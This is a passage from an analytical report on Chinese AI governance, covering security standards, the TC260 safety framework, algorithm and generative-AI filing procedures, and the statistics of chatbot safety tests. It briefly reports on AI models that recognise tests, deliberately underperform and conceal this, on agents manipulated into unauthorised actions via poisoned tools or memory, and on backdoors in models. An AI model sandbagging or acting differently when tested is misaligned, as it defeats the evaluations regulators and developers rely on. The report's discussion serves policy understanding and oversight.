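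Outside finance, the standards deal mainly with security. GB/T 42888-2023, a recommended national standard in force since 1 March 2024, covers how to assess the security of machine-learning algorithms. Code of China, which sells translated standards, lists it as valid in its catalogue entry, *Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023).

Local bodies build on national standards. In 2025 the Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association (四川省网络空间安全协会, 2025) prepared a draft standard on algorithm security assessment that aligns with GB/T 42888-2023 and with GB/T 45225-2025, which covers the assessment of deep-learning algorithms. The draft has chapters on generative AI and on discriminative AI, which classifies or predicts. Another chapter covers testing against adversarial attacks, in which small changes to an input mislead a model. Such tests can show that a model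 withstands an attack without showing why it gives a particular answer.

Explainability is more prominent in a document with less legal weight, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that Version 1.0 listed lack of explainability among the risks inherent in AI technology, and describes the Framework as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. Version 2.0 followed a year later. It refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

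The current version dates from 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, as Xinhua reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026) lists insufficient explainability first among the safety risks of algorithms, ahead of bias and weak robustness. It describes deep learning's operation as complex and its reasoning as opaque. As a result, it may be hard to predict or attribute outputs, correct errors quickly and establish who is responsible.

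This practical account of why explainability matters mostly concerns engineers and investigators. It leaves out An Jincheng's borrower, who wants to know what to change before she reapplies. Version 3.0 also treats two related problems as separate risks. Developers may fail to record their training data, and the makers of closed models may set safety rules that outsiders can hardly audit.

The Framework is not a legal test that companies pass or fail. In a broadcast interview published by Hangzhou Net (杭州网) as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can use to supervise companies. Li Yangchun, of one of the institutes that worked on the Framework, described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

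That system is still incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Both men spoke in China National Radio's (央广网) *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wang did not name explainability among the gaps, perhaps because officials see it as less urgent, or just harder to turn into a routine test.

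### Ethics reviews and guidance on AI agents

The newest documents cover a wider range of AI, but most of them are advisory. On 13 January 2026 TC260 released for comment four draft practice guides on the safe application of AI, the first of which covers general principles, according to Han Kun's list of new regulations. In May it issued ethics and safety guidelines for developing, deploying and using AI. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, classes these guidelines as non-mandatory, along with a TC260 practice guide on deploying and using AI agents.

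The ethics review rules that took effect in March 2026 are stricter. According to Legal 500, an organisation's own ethics committee reviews most AI activities. Outside experts may also have to review some high-risk ones, such as systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI where safety is critical. The rules therefore give some developers another group to explain their systems to before they proceed. How much a committee learns will depend on its expertise and the questions it asks, and members of an internal committee may be reluctant to delay their employer's product.

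For AI agents, records of actions may matter more than explanations of the model. In *China's new AI rules*, Sarah Zhao describes systems that plan tasks, use several tools and act with limited human intervention, and warns that attackers have manipulated such agents into unauthorised actions. Version 3.0 of the Framework lists similar dangers, including excessive permissions, poisoned tools and corrupted memory. If an agent sends a customer's file to the wrong person, an investigator first needs to know what instructions it received, which tools it called and whose permissions it used. A good log could provide this information even if nobody can explain the neural network that chose each step.

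### Do the standards require insight into a neural network?

No Chinese standard described here legally requires a company to understand what happens inside a neural network. The only mandatory one, GB 45438-2025, covers labels on AI-generated content. The others, including GB/T 45654-2025 on safety requirements for generative AI services, are recommended or advisory.

The central bank's standard doesn't require insight into a model's internal workings, even from a bank that follows it voluntarily. The six outside methods work on any model because they don't depend on its internal structure. Assessors may look at the code and training data, and the bank must define its parameters, but defining a parameter in a program file is much easier than explaining what millions of learned weights do together. Searching for influential training examples may use a network's internal calculations, but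 it links a result to past data without showing how the network reached that result. A bank can also skip this search by choosing the other two example-based methods.

This approach is reasonable for credit scoring. The inputs are named quantities such as income and debt, so an analyst can vary one and see how the score changes. These tests could reveal, for example, that a model penalises applicants for living in a certain district. The standard's main weakness here is that it doesn't include a measure of how accurate an explanation must be. The central bank could add one without requiring anyone to interpret individual neurons.

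The approach works less well for large language models. The central bank evidently designed its tests for smaller systems, since its speed tests allow at most a day for training and exempt applications that process language, speech or images. A chatbot's input is a passage of text, so there may be no single variable to plot. Tests of behaviour also assume that a model acts the same way in tests as in use. Version 3.0 of the Framework cites industry reports of models that recognised a test, deliberately performed worse and concealed this. A credit-scoring model cannot do this, but if a language model can, even a long record of good test results may not show how it will behave in use.

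## The algorithm filing: what firms submit and what is published

An internet company describes its algorithm to officials mainly through the algorithm filing, an online form with several documents attached. The Algorithm Provisions list only a few of the items the filing must contain. Outsiders can learn more from the filing system's user manual, which the CAC published in February 2022, and from law firms that have guided clients through the process.

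### Who has to file

The Provisions do not define "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation, so lawyers borrow a definition from 2018 rules on security assessment. Xie and Zhao (解石坡、赵攀, 2023) set out that definition in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun. It covers forums, blogs, chat groups, livestreams, short videos and mini programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people for particular activities.

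The list names short-video apps. It is less clear whether shopping or travel apps meet the test, but Xie and Zhao advise reading it broadly. In their experience, a service may meet it if its audience is open-ended, or if users can comment, leave messages or post. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru (王渝伟、杨欣如), of the law firm Guantao, go further in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)* and suggest that providing information to the public may be enough. The summary in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide on the Guangzhou city government's website, omits the test and applies the filing requirement to every company that uses recommendation algorithms to serve users. A margin comment in the guide quotes Article 24, which contains the test.

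The company that runs the service must file. Liu Tianlong (刘田龙, 2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, finds this reasonable because an algorithm affects users only once someone turns it into a service. The rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated images, video and voices) also require suppliers of the technology to file. According to *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a guide to the procedure by the law firm Zhong Lun, a company that both supplies such technology and runs a service on it must file in each role for the same algorithm, and a company that buys the technology must file even if its supplier already has.

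### The company, the algorithm and the product

A company filing the recommendation feed of a new short-video app must first open an account and upload documents about itself. These are its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the person responsible for the algorithm, proof that the person responsible for the algorithm works there, a signed commitment, and its ICP record or licence, which websites and apps need to operate in mainland China. The company also completes a table naming its algorithm security department and its policies on self-assessment, monitoring, emergencies, penalties for violations and ethics review. Officials check this material by hand and must approve it before the company can enter information about the algorithm.

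This block contains nothing about how the feed works. It does give officials a named person to call when something goes wrong.

The second block covers the algorithm. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter article, went through the user manual field by field. The first page asks for the algorithm's type, name, launch date, version number and field of use. The company also uploads its self-assessment report and its proposed public statement there, each up to 20 megabytes. The next page asks for more detail:

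- a description of the algorithm, in at most 200 characters
- the setting in which the company uses it, chosen from a menu
- whether the input data include biometric or identity information
- the names and brief descriptions of open-source training datasets
- the same for datasets that the company built itself
- the algorithm's "strategy"
- its risks and the measures to prevent them.

Accounts differ on whether firms must list their training data in the filing. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the form as requiring the name and source of every dataset used to train the model. Pekingnology read the same manual and concluded that a company may leave the whole training-data section blank. Both could be right about what they saw, since a form can have a field for every dataset without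 requiring firms to fill it in. If the fields are optional, the CAC may have no list of training data for some of the feeds in its register.

Neither account describes the strategy and risk pages, because the manual contains no screenshots of them. Pi and colleagues list model architecture and the algorithm's logic among the detailed attributes that companies submit, so the strategy page may be fairly technical.

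The third block links the algorithm to a product. The company gives the app's name and status, the type of users it serves, whether they must register under their real names, and how many use it each month. It then describes each function that relies on the algorithm, in fewer than 500 characters, and the path a user follows through the app to reach it. It must also describe the controls for personalisation and the protections for minors. An official can use this information to open the app, find the function and check whether the control for turning off personalisation is where the company said it was.

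### Seven templates for the self-assessment report

The self-assessment report is probably the most demanding part of the filing. According to Zhong Lun, it describes the algorithm's workflow, data, model and intervention strategies, and how the service uses them. It then assesses the risks, explains the controls and reaches a conclusion about security.

The CAC provides seven templates for it. The Provisions name five types of algorithm, but the templates treat searching and filtering as separate types, and divide generative AI between companies that serve users and companies that supply technology to other businesses. All seven templates cover risk mitigation and users' rights. Pi and colleagues compared their other requirements:

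| Type of algorithm | Content governance | Evaluation of decisions | Diversity of content | Model security | Data security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Information retrieval | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Content filtering | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Ranking and selection | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Scheduling and dispatch | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
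| Generative AI, technical support | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI, service provider | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |

Most of this is sensible. The template for delivery platforms requires an evaluation of decisions because dispatch systems assign work to people, and the one for feeds covers diversity because a feed can keep showing viewers a narrow range of topics. The data security column is harder to understand. A feed runs on viewing histories and often on location, yet only the generative AI templates require companies to address data security separately. Article 7 of the Provisions requires every recommendation service to have data security systems, so the company must still protect the data even if its report need not cover the subject separately.

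Explainability is not one of the report's seven headings, though a template might include it under users' rights. A company filing a feed algorithm also does not have to evaluate individual decisions, so it could complete its report without checking whether it can tell a creator why her video ranked low.

Pi and colleagues think the templates show a sophisticated grasp of how algorithms differ. Liu, however, finds the required contents generic and complains that they do not become more detailed as the risk rises.

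The two views are compatible because the templates vary by type of algorithm, not by level of risk. A feed with hundreds of millions of users is filed on the same template as one with a few thousand. Article 23 requires regulators to grade services by factors such as user numbers, the importance of the data and the degree of interference in users' behaviour, but the templates do not appear to reflect this.

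Sheehan and Du compare the filing with model cards, short documents that many AI developers publish about their models. Both may cover architecture, uses, training data and sensitive data. Model cards usually focus on performance, including whether a model works equally well for different demographic groups. The Chinese filing focuses on security, and the government decides what counts as a security risk.

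### No sign of a demand for source code

When the CAC published its first 30 entries in August 2022, the BBC reported that Chinese internet giants had handed over algorithm data, and Bloomberg was unsure how much of their underlying software regulators had seen in private. The user manual shows no requirement to submit source code, though the missing screenshots leave a little doubt. Sheehan and Du concluded that the government does not appear to have gained direct access to algorithms or code through the register, and found that other reporting supported this.

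Code might not have helped officials much. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which staff of ByteDance, Douyin's owner, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to the CAC. Officials who need such explanations would probably find a clear description of the feed's objectives and data more useful than its code. Inspectors might still ask for code later, under their power to demand technical and data support.

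### What the public can read

The company drafts its own public statement. The Guangzhou guide gives four headings for it: the algorithm's basic principles, how it operates, where the company uses it, and its purpose. Zhong Lun advises companies to follow industry practice without revealing trade secrets, noting that the CAC has set no detailed requirements.

The results vary. Sheehan and Du found that the first entries contained almost no meaningful detail. Weibo, a microblogging platform, described its list of trending searches as the sum of search, discussion and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". They point out that an outsider could more or less have guessed this formula.

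Douyin's statement, which Pekingnology translated, is more informative. It lists data the feed uses, including device information, location, clicks, viewing time, likes and shares. A model estimates how likely a user is to interact with a video, and the system then sorts and spreads out the candidates. Each round of recommendations includes some categories the user seldom watches, plus a random item, to avoid an "information cocoon". But the statement omits how much viewing time counts compared with likes and how large the share of unfamiliar videos is, so nobody can use it to check whether the feed offers much variety.

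Youku, a video site, discloses in its public statement (优酷算法推荐服务公示) that it uses predicted preferences to push content and commercial messages in other companies' apps as well as its own, which users might not have guessed. It says its search algorithm is meant to help users find the videos they want quickly, a purpose shared by any search engine.

The table sets the main contents of a filing beside what reaches the public.

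| Subject | Filed with the CAC | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Licence, responsible people, security department and policies | Name |
| Algorithm | Type, name, version, launch date, architecture, logic | Type, name, filing number, and a general account of principles and operation |
| Data | Fields for training datasets and sources; use of biometric or identity information | Whatever the company chooses to mention |
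| Risks | Self-assessment report, risks and preventive measures | No report |
| Product | Functions, access paths, monthly users, personalisation controls, protection of minors | Name, use and main purpose |

Sources also differ on how easily the public can find the published part. Pi and colleagues found no search tool, but Liu describes a public query function in the filing system. He may mean a way to look up a known algorithm, which is much easier to provide than a way to explore the whole register. App users have a more direct route, because Article 26 requires the company to display its filing number prominently and link to the published information.

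### Review, filing number and later changes

The Provisions, in DigiChina's translation, set four deadlines:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First filing | Company | 10 working days from the start of the service |
| Decision on the filing | National or provincial internet office | 30 working days from receipt |
| Report of a change | Company | 10 working days from the change |
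| Cancellation | Company | 20 working days from the end of the service |

The office must accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry. It must refuse an incomplete filing and give the reason. In practice this takes longer than the law suggests, usually two to three months according to Xie and Zhao, because officials often ask for corrections. Zhong Lun reports more than two months in some cases.

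Firms must report changes to the filed information within ten working days, which is awkward for a feed whose model updates constantly. Ordinary retraining may not count if the description, data sources and risks stay the same. But the form includes a version number, so a literal reading would require an update for every new version, which could be a heavy burden for a company that releases one every week. The Provisions do not explain which changes are too small to report.

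Regulators also cancel a filing themselves if the company obtained it with false materials, stopped the service without cancelling it, or lost its website or business licence through a serious violation.

### Is the filing a record or a permit?

Under the text of the Provisions, a company may launch its feed before filing. If the company took all ten working days it has to file and the office took all thirty it has to process the filing, the feed could run lawfully for about eight weeks without a filing number. The office must accept any complete filing, and the article does not mention a test of whether the algorithm is safe.

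Pi and colleagues describe the system as pre-market approval and write that deployment without a filing number is illegal. That is hard to reconcile with Article 24, which gives firms a period after first launch in which to file. Part of the problem is that they use one term, *beian*, for the algorithm filing, the generative AI filing and the lighter registration. In their own comparison, they describe the review of an algorithm filing as a procedural check through the online system and say that substantive review, with testing, is reserved for large models, so "approval" fits the large-model procedure much better.

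Chinese legal scholars disagree about this too. Liu sorts their views into four positions:

- The filing is a permit, because an unfiled product may not enter the market.
- It is an official confirmation, because the state publicly recognises that the company has met the requirements.
- It is a notification, which gives the government information for later policy and enforcement.
- It is a "factual act" of collecting and archiving information, which does not itself change anyone's rights or duties.

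If the filing is only a notification, the company remains responsible for any harm its algorithm causes and cannot defend itself by pointing to its filing number. Treating the filing as a permit would give the company a stronger argument that officials accepted the risk.

Liu prefers the fourth position. He argues that officials check only the form of the materials, and that a permit would create a barrier to entry and hold back technology. The first argument fits the text well, but the second is a reason not to want a permit system and does not show that China lacks one. He then undermines his case by calling for strict review and approval before launch, which would make the filing much like a permit. He cites Articles 24 and 25 in support, although the filing period in Article 24 starts only when the service begins. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a paper on filings for generative AI, is more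 consistent and proposes confirming that the authority's duties are to receive materials and review procedure.

App stores have made the legal classification less important for many companies. The deep synthesis rules allow stores to refuse, suspend or remove apps that have not met the filing requirement. Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July 2023 one leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services and told developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. Pi and colleagues report that some stores now require a filing number for new listings. A developer who needs such a listing to reach customers has to file before launch, even though Article 24 allows filing afterwards.

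Zhong Lun goes further and reads the Generative AI Measures as requiring the algorithm filing before a product enters the market. Article 17 does not clearly support this. It requires providers to carry out a security assessment and to file under the Algorithm Provisions, whose ten-day period would seem to apply as well.

The algorithm filing is probably best described as legally a record, but one that often works as a permit for new apps. An established website that adds a recommendation feed may still be able to launch the feed before filing. But officials must approve the website's account before it can submit anything about the algorithm, so it would be wise to start the paperwork before launch day.

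### What the register shows about the industry

Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese and British registers by reading the legal texts, official explanations and submission templates in both countries. They looked at each register's aims, legal basis, scope, information requirements and publication, and counted the public entries. These sources show how the Chinese system is meant to work, but the researchers could not observe how officials verify a filing.

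The register began with recommendation algorithms and now consists mostly of generative AI. The first list of deep synthesis algorithms, in June 2023, had 41 entries, and Liu counted a total of 940 by April 2024. Of the 5,822 entries that Pi and colleagues found as of November 2025, 67.3% were for generative AI services and another 20% were for technical support to such services. That leaves about 740 entries for the feeds, search engines, rankings, filters and dispatch systems that the Provisions originally targeted.

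More recent official totals cover the separate generative AI filing. The CAC counted 1,245 services filed and 955 applications registered by 31 October 2026 in its November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026). The same chatbot can appear both in these figures and in the algorithm register.

Tencent had the most entries in the algorithm register, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23, Baidu with 19, SenseTime with 16 and Xiaobing, a former Microsoft research project, with 14. About 76% of the 3,787 organisations had filed only one algorithm. DeepSeek had two entries, the first published in June 2024, seven months before its model became famous worldwide.

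The British register has the opposite strengths. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish records of algorithmic tools that affect the public, and central government departments have had to do so since February 2024. The records are searchable and cover details such as a tool's data, model, risks and human review, but by 2025 there were only about eighty. Nobody approves tools through the register, and departments face no penalty for leaving one out. The police forces of Hampshire and Thames Valley published a record of a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse, which listed 46 risk factors, and promised an impact assessment before deployment. As of 2025 they had not added the assessment or disclosed in the record that the project was on hold. The register also excludes private companies, so it does not cover commercial video feeds.

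Pi and colleagues argue that enough entries can reveal the shape of an industry even when the individual entries are poor. This is convincing for some questions. The register shows how quickly companies moved into generative AI and that thousands of small organisations took part. An attentive reader could have noticed DeepSeek there well before January 2025.

The number of filings is a poor guide to a company's influence. DeepSeek, for example, has only two entries. Pi and colleagues see repeated filings as concentrated among a few technology leaders, but the top five account for only 105 entries, under 2% of the total. The total can also include the same algorithm more than once, since a company can file it in two roles, and many companies may each file a service built on the same supplier's technology. Local governments have added a further incentive to file. Pi and colleagues cite a Shenzhen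 subsidy of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, so some of the growth in filings may reflect subsidies.

The CAC is in a much better position to study the industry than researchers who rely on the public lists, because companies also give it their monthly user numbers. It could rank feeds by audience and examine the risks of the largest first. The public lists don't show which feeds are widely used and which have hardly any users.

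## The security assessment and filing of generative AI services

A company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public usually needs two filing numbers. Officials mainly check forms and documents for the algorithm filing. For the generative AI filing, often called the large-model filing (大模型备案), they also review the training data and test the model.

Both duties go back to Article 17 of the Generative AI Measures. As Xie and Zhao set out, the article requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing but does not mention a second filing with its own number. Regulators appear to have built this second filing, the large-model filing, around the security assessment, and the Guangzhou guide cites Article 17 when introducing it. A chatbot would probably need the algorithm filing even without Article 17, because the deep synthesis rules also require one, and Xie, Ren and Zhou count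 text generation among the technologies those rules cover.

According to Pi and colleagues, the generative AI filing focuses on the model's capabilities and how well the company can control them. It overlaps with the algorithm filing, whose templates for generative AI already cover model and data security.

On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single online system for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings, and closed the old algorithm filing system. The public can search the new system by company name, filing name or number, according to IT Home (IT之家), a technology news site. This is an improvement on the Word documents that Pi and colleagues had to work with.

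### Who needs the full filing

A company that offers the public its own model needs the full filing. If an app uses a model that someone else has already filed, for example through an API (a connection that lets one program use another), its provider only has to register with the local internet office. The provider receives a "launch number" (上线编号) instead of a filing number.

The boundary is less clear for a company that retrains a filed model on its own data. The November notice from the CAC (国家网信办) reserves registration for apps that call a filed model "directly" (直接). This suggests that a retrained model needs its own filing, but neither the notice nor the Guangzhou guide addresses the case.

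Under Article 2 of the Generative AI Measures, developers that do not offer their model to the public in mainland China need neither a security assessment nor a filing, regardless of how much computing power they used to train it.

A filing can also be tied to particular devices. In November 2026, Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, completed a filing that added tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed in *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), a report by the financial news outlet 第一财经.

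The official totals have grown quickly. The figures for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), those for August from 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and those for October from the CAC's notice.

| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
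| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 apps while the CAC completed 133 filings, so more of the new services build on other companies' models. Zhuang Rongwen's figure of more than 1,300 filings, published on 1 December, is more recent but less precise.

Much larger numbers also circulate in English, and they come from the algorithm register. The consultancy Trivium China compiled the CAC's algorithm registrations into a spreadsheet for its *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* used that data to count 3,739 generative AI tools from about 2,353 companies by April 2025. MLex's figures imply that only 302 services had completed the generative AI filing by the end of 2024. The WIRED headline *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* also fits the algorithm register, with its 3,787 organisations,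 rather than the much shorter list of filed services.

### From the provincial office to the CAC

The table condenses the six-step procedure in the Guangzhou guide. "Practice" means that officials follow the step even though the Measures do not set it out.

| Stage | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | The company approaches its provincial internet office and gets the filing form | Practice |
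| Self-assessment | The company assesses its service, writes the documents and prepares test accounts | Article 17 for the duty; a recommended standard for the method |
| Provincial review | Officials read the documents and test the model | Practice |
| Central review | The CAC reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review | Practice |
| Publication | The CAC issues a number and adds the service to its public list | CAC notices |

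If the provincial office is dissatisfied, it gives the company feedback, and the company revises its documents or adjusts the model before applying again. Officials can therefore influence how a chatbot behaves without issuing a formal order that outsiders could read. A company that fails the central review has to start the filing again.

The guide gives no deadline for either review, although the algorithm filing has one. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported this and said that 216 large models had been filed in the city, the most in the country. No published rule entitles companies elsewhere to the same speed or help.

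### What the company hands over

The filing form covers the company and its product, the algorithm's mechanisms, the training data and the arrangements for moderating content. According to the Guangzhou guide, the company also supplies:

- a security assessment report, which apps that only register do not need
- the service agreement and privacy policy that users accept
- the rules its staff or contractors follow when they label training data
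- its list of blocked keywords
- its test questions
- details of the API and two kinds of test account, one with the extra moderation layer and one without.

The labelling rules may be the most revealing of these documents. Labellers mark sample answers as good or bad, and the company trains the model on their judgements, so the rules show what behaviour the company is trying to produce. The keyword list is cruder, because it shows which terms the company filters, but a model can discuss a forbidden subject without using any of them.

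By comparing accounts with and without moderation, officials can distinguish the model's own behavior from the effect of its filters. Suppose a tester asks for a defamatory story about a real person. If only the account without moderation produces the story, the filter is blocking it on the other account, and a user who got around the filter would get the story. If both accounts refuse, the model itself has probably learned to refuse.

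### GB/T 45654-2025 and its predecessor

The assessment mainly uses GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard in force since 1 November 2025. CSET translated it into English as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard is expressly meant to support filing, registration and testing. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which develop their own models, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

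The 2025 standard grew out of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. AGORA's archived copy, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, gives its scope as training data, models and safety measures, and the 2025 standard keeps this three-part structure. TC260-003 also had a clause on the security of the hardware and software supply chain behind a model. The new standard has no separate clause on this, but it requires regular security audits of development frameworks and code.

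English texts call this both a "security" and a "safety" assessment. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both meanings, according to a translator's note in CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, an English translation of the 2024 draft standard.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism or pornography, spreading harmful falsehoods |
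| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harming health, defaming someone, invading privacy |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

The first group closely follows the content that Article 4 of the Measures bans. Regulators in any country would recognize most of the others. The list has no separate category for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or for a model that deceives its developers, although officials could place some of these answers under national security or the catch-all categories.

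#### Training data

The company has to sample each source of data, such as a website or an open-source dataset, before collecting from it. The company must not collect from a source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains one of the 29 risks in the first four groups. The company repeats the check after collection. The standard sets no minimum size for these samples.

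The company must then filter everything it has collected. Assessors manually check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% of them must be clean. They also use software to check at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must be clean.

Other rules cover where the training data comes from. The company needs licences for open-source data, contracts for purchased data, collection records for data it gathered itself, and users' permission to train on what they type. It must not scrape a website whose owner has prohibited this in the site's robots.txt file. If it uses data from outside mainland China, it must combine them "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

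The strictest check is on personal information. Assessors draw at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and the company fails if it cannot show consent or another legal ground for every item that contains personal information. This requirement looks very hard to meet for a model trained on billions of web pages full of names, unless officials interpret the other legal grounds generously. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's more stringent measures, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

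#### Questions, refusals and pass rates

The company compiles a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test the safety of the model's answers. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870.

Two further question banks test refusals. One contains at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the other contains at least 500 it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health. A company therefore cannot comply by having its chatbot decline every question about Chinese politics. For a specialised model, the second bank may omit subjects outside the model's field, but the company must then include them in the first.

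| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in the minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe | 100 |
| Safe answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 |

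The company must update its question banks at least monthly and its keyword library, which needs at least 10,000 entries, at least weekly.

#### What users must be told

The standard requires a chatbot company to state in a prominent place, such as the homepage, who the service is suitable for and for what purposes. Users must also be able to find the service's limitations, the personal information it collects and why, and "summary information" on its models and algorithms. The standard does not specify how much the summary must contain. If the company trains on users' messages, it must offer an easy way to opt out, such as an option no more than four clicks from the main screen.

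The standard makes disclosure of the underlying foundation model optional in an assessment, but the CAC's November notice requires apps already on the market to display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use. Customers can therefore find out whose model a shopping assistant uses, but they do not get the test results.

### The arithmetic for one chatbot

Suppose a company tests its chatbot on 1,000 items from its question bank and human reviewers find 100 unsafe answers. The chatbot passes because exactly 90% of its answers are safe, but it would fail with 101 unsafe answers.

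The 10% failure rate applies to the model's raw output, before any filter has removed bad answers. The standard sets no pass mark for what reaches users after filtering. The questions are also concentrated on risky subjects, while most people ask a chatbot about things like homework or recipes, so the share of unsafe answers in everyday use should be far lower.

The pass mark also covers all 31 risks together, with no minimum for each. Suppose the company's bank has 2,000 questions, including only the required 20 on each of the seven risks to other people's rights, or 140 in total. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 70 of these. The chatbot could answer all of them unsafely, defaming people and disclosing private details, and score about 93% if it made no other mistakes.

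The same can happen with a more political risk. If the bank has only the minimum 50 questions on ethnic hatred, about 25 will appear in the sample of 1,000. If the refusal bank of 500 has only the minimum 20, about 12 will appear in the sample of 300. A model that failed all of them could still meet both published thresholds, though officials doing their own tests would probably notice and object.

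A sample of 1,000 is good at measuring common failures. If the questions came at random from a large pool and the model failed 10% of them, the true rate for that pool would very likely be between 8% and 12%. It is poor at finding rare ones. Imagine that the chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice once in every 10,000 conversations. Even if the testers drew their 1,000 questions at random from real conversations, the chance of missing the problem entirely would be:

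(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

So the test would miss it nine times out of ten. Testers would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even a perfect score would not rule out failures, because zero failures in 1,000 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 in 1,000.

Even a low failure rate produces many failures on a popular service. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had more than 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). If each had just one conversation a month, a failure rate of one in 10,000 conversations would produce about 38,000 failures a month.

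Targeted questions can improve the odds of finding a failure. A tester who suspects that a model gives bad advice about drug doses can ask it 1,000 questions about them. But this works only for failures that someone has thought of, and the results no longer estimate how often those failures occur in normal use.

### What the regulator learns about the model

Officials learn a lot from a complete package about where the training data came from, what the company tried to remove, how it taught the model to behave and how the model answers sensitive questions. They learn much less about how the model arrives at those answers. The standard has a section on transparency to users but no explainability requirement, and none of its tests examines a model's reasoning.

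The standard comes closest to this in its rule on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. The company must regularly inspect its model for them. Assessors check that the company has a detection method and has kept records, but the standard does not require them to test the method by planting a backdoor. The filing form also covers the algorithm's mechanisms, but a general description would probably be enough.

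It is unclear how much of the package officials can verify. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully check such detailed submissions. A provincial office can read a sample of labelling records, but it would find it much harder to establish that a company has disclosed all its data sources, because officials would need to know about data that do not appear in the records.

### Is it enough to test behaviour?

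There are good reasons to concentrate on what a model does. Most of the 31 risks are things a chatbot might write, and a defamatory answer does the same harm whatever happened inside the network. Officials can test any model through an ordinary account, without seeing its code or relying on the developer's explanation, whereas an explainability requirement might only have produced more documents. The numbers also give companies definite targets, which the transparency clauses in the Measures do not.

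The test's weakness is that a company can prepare for it. The company writes its own question bank, and the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but the standard does not require the company to keep the final test questions separate from those used in training. A good score may therefore partly reflect training on the same or similar questions. Monthly updates help only if the new questions are substantially different. Officials could avoid the problem by using secret questions in the provincial test, and perhaps they do, but the Guangzhou guide does not describe their questions.

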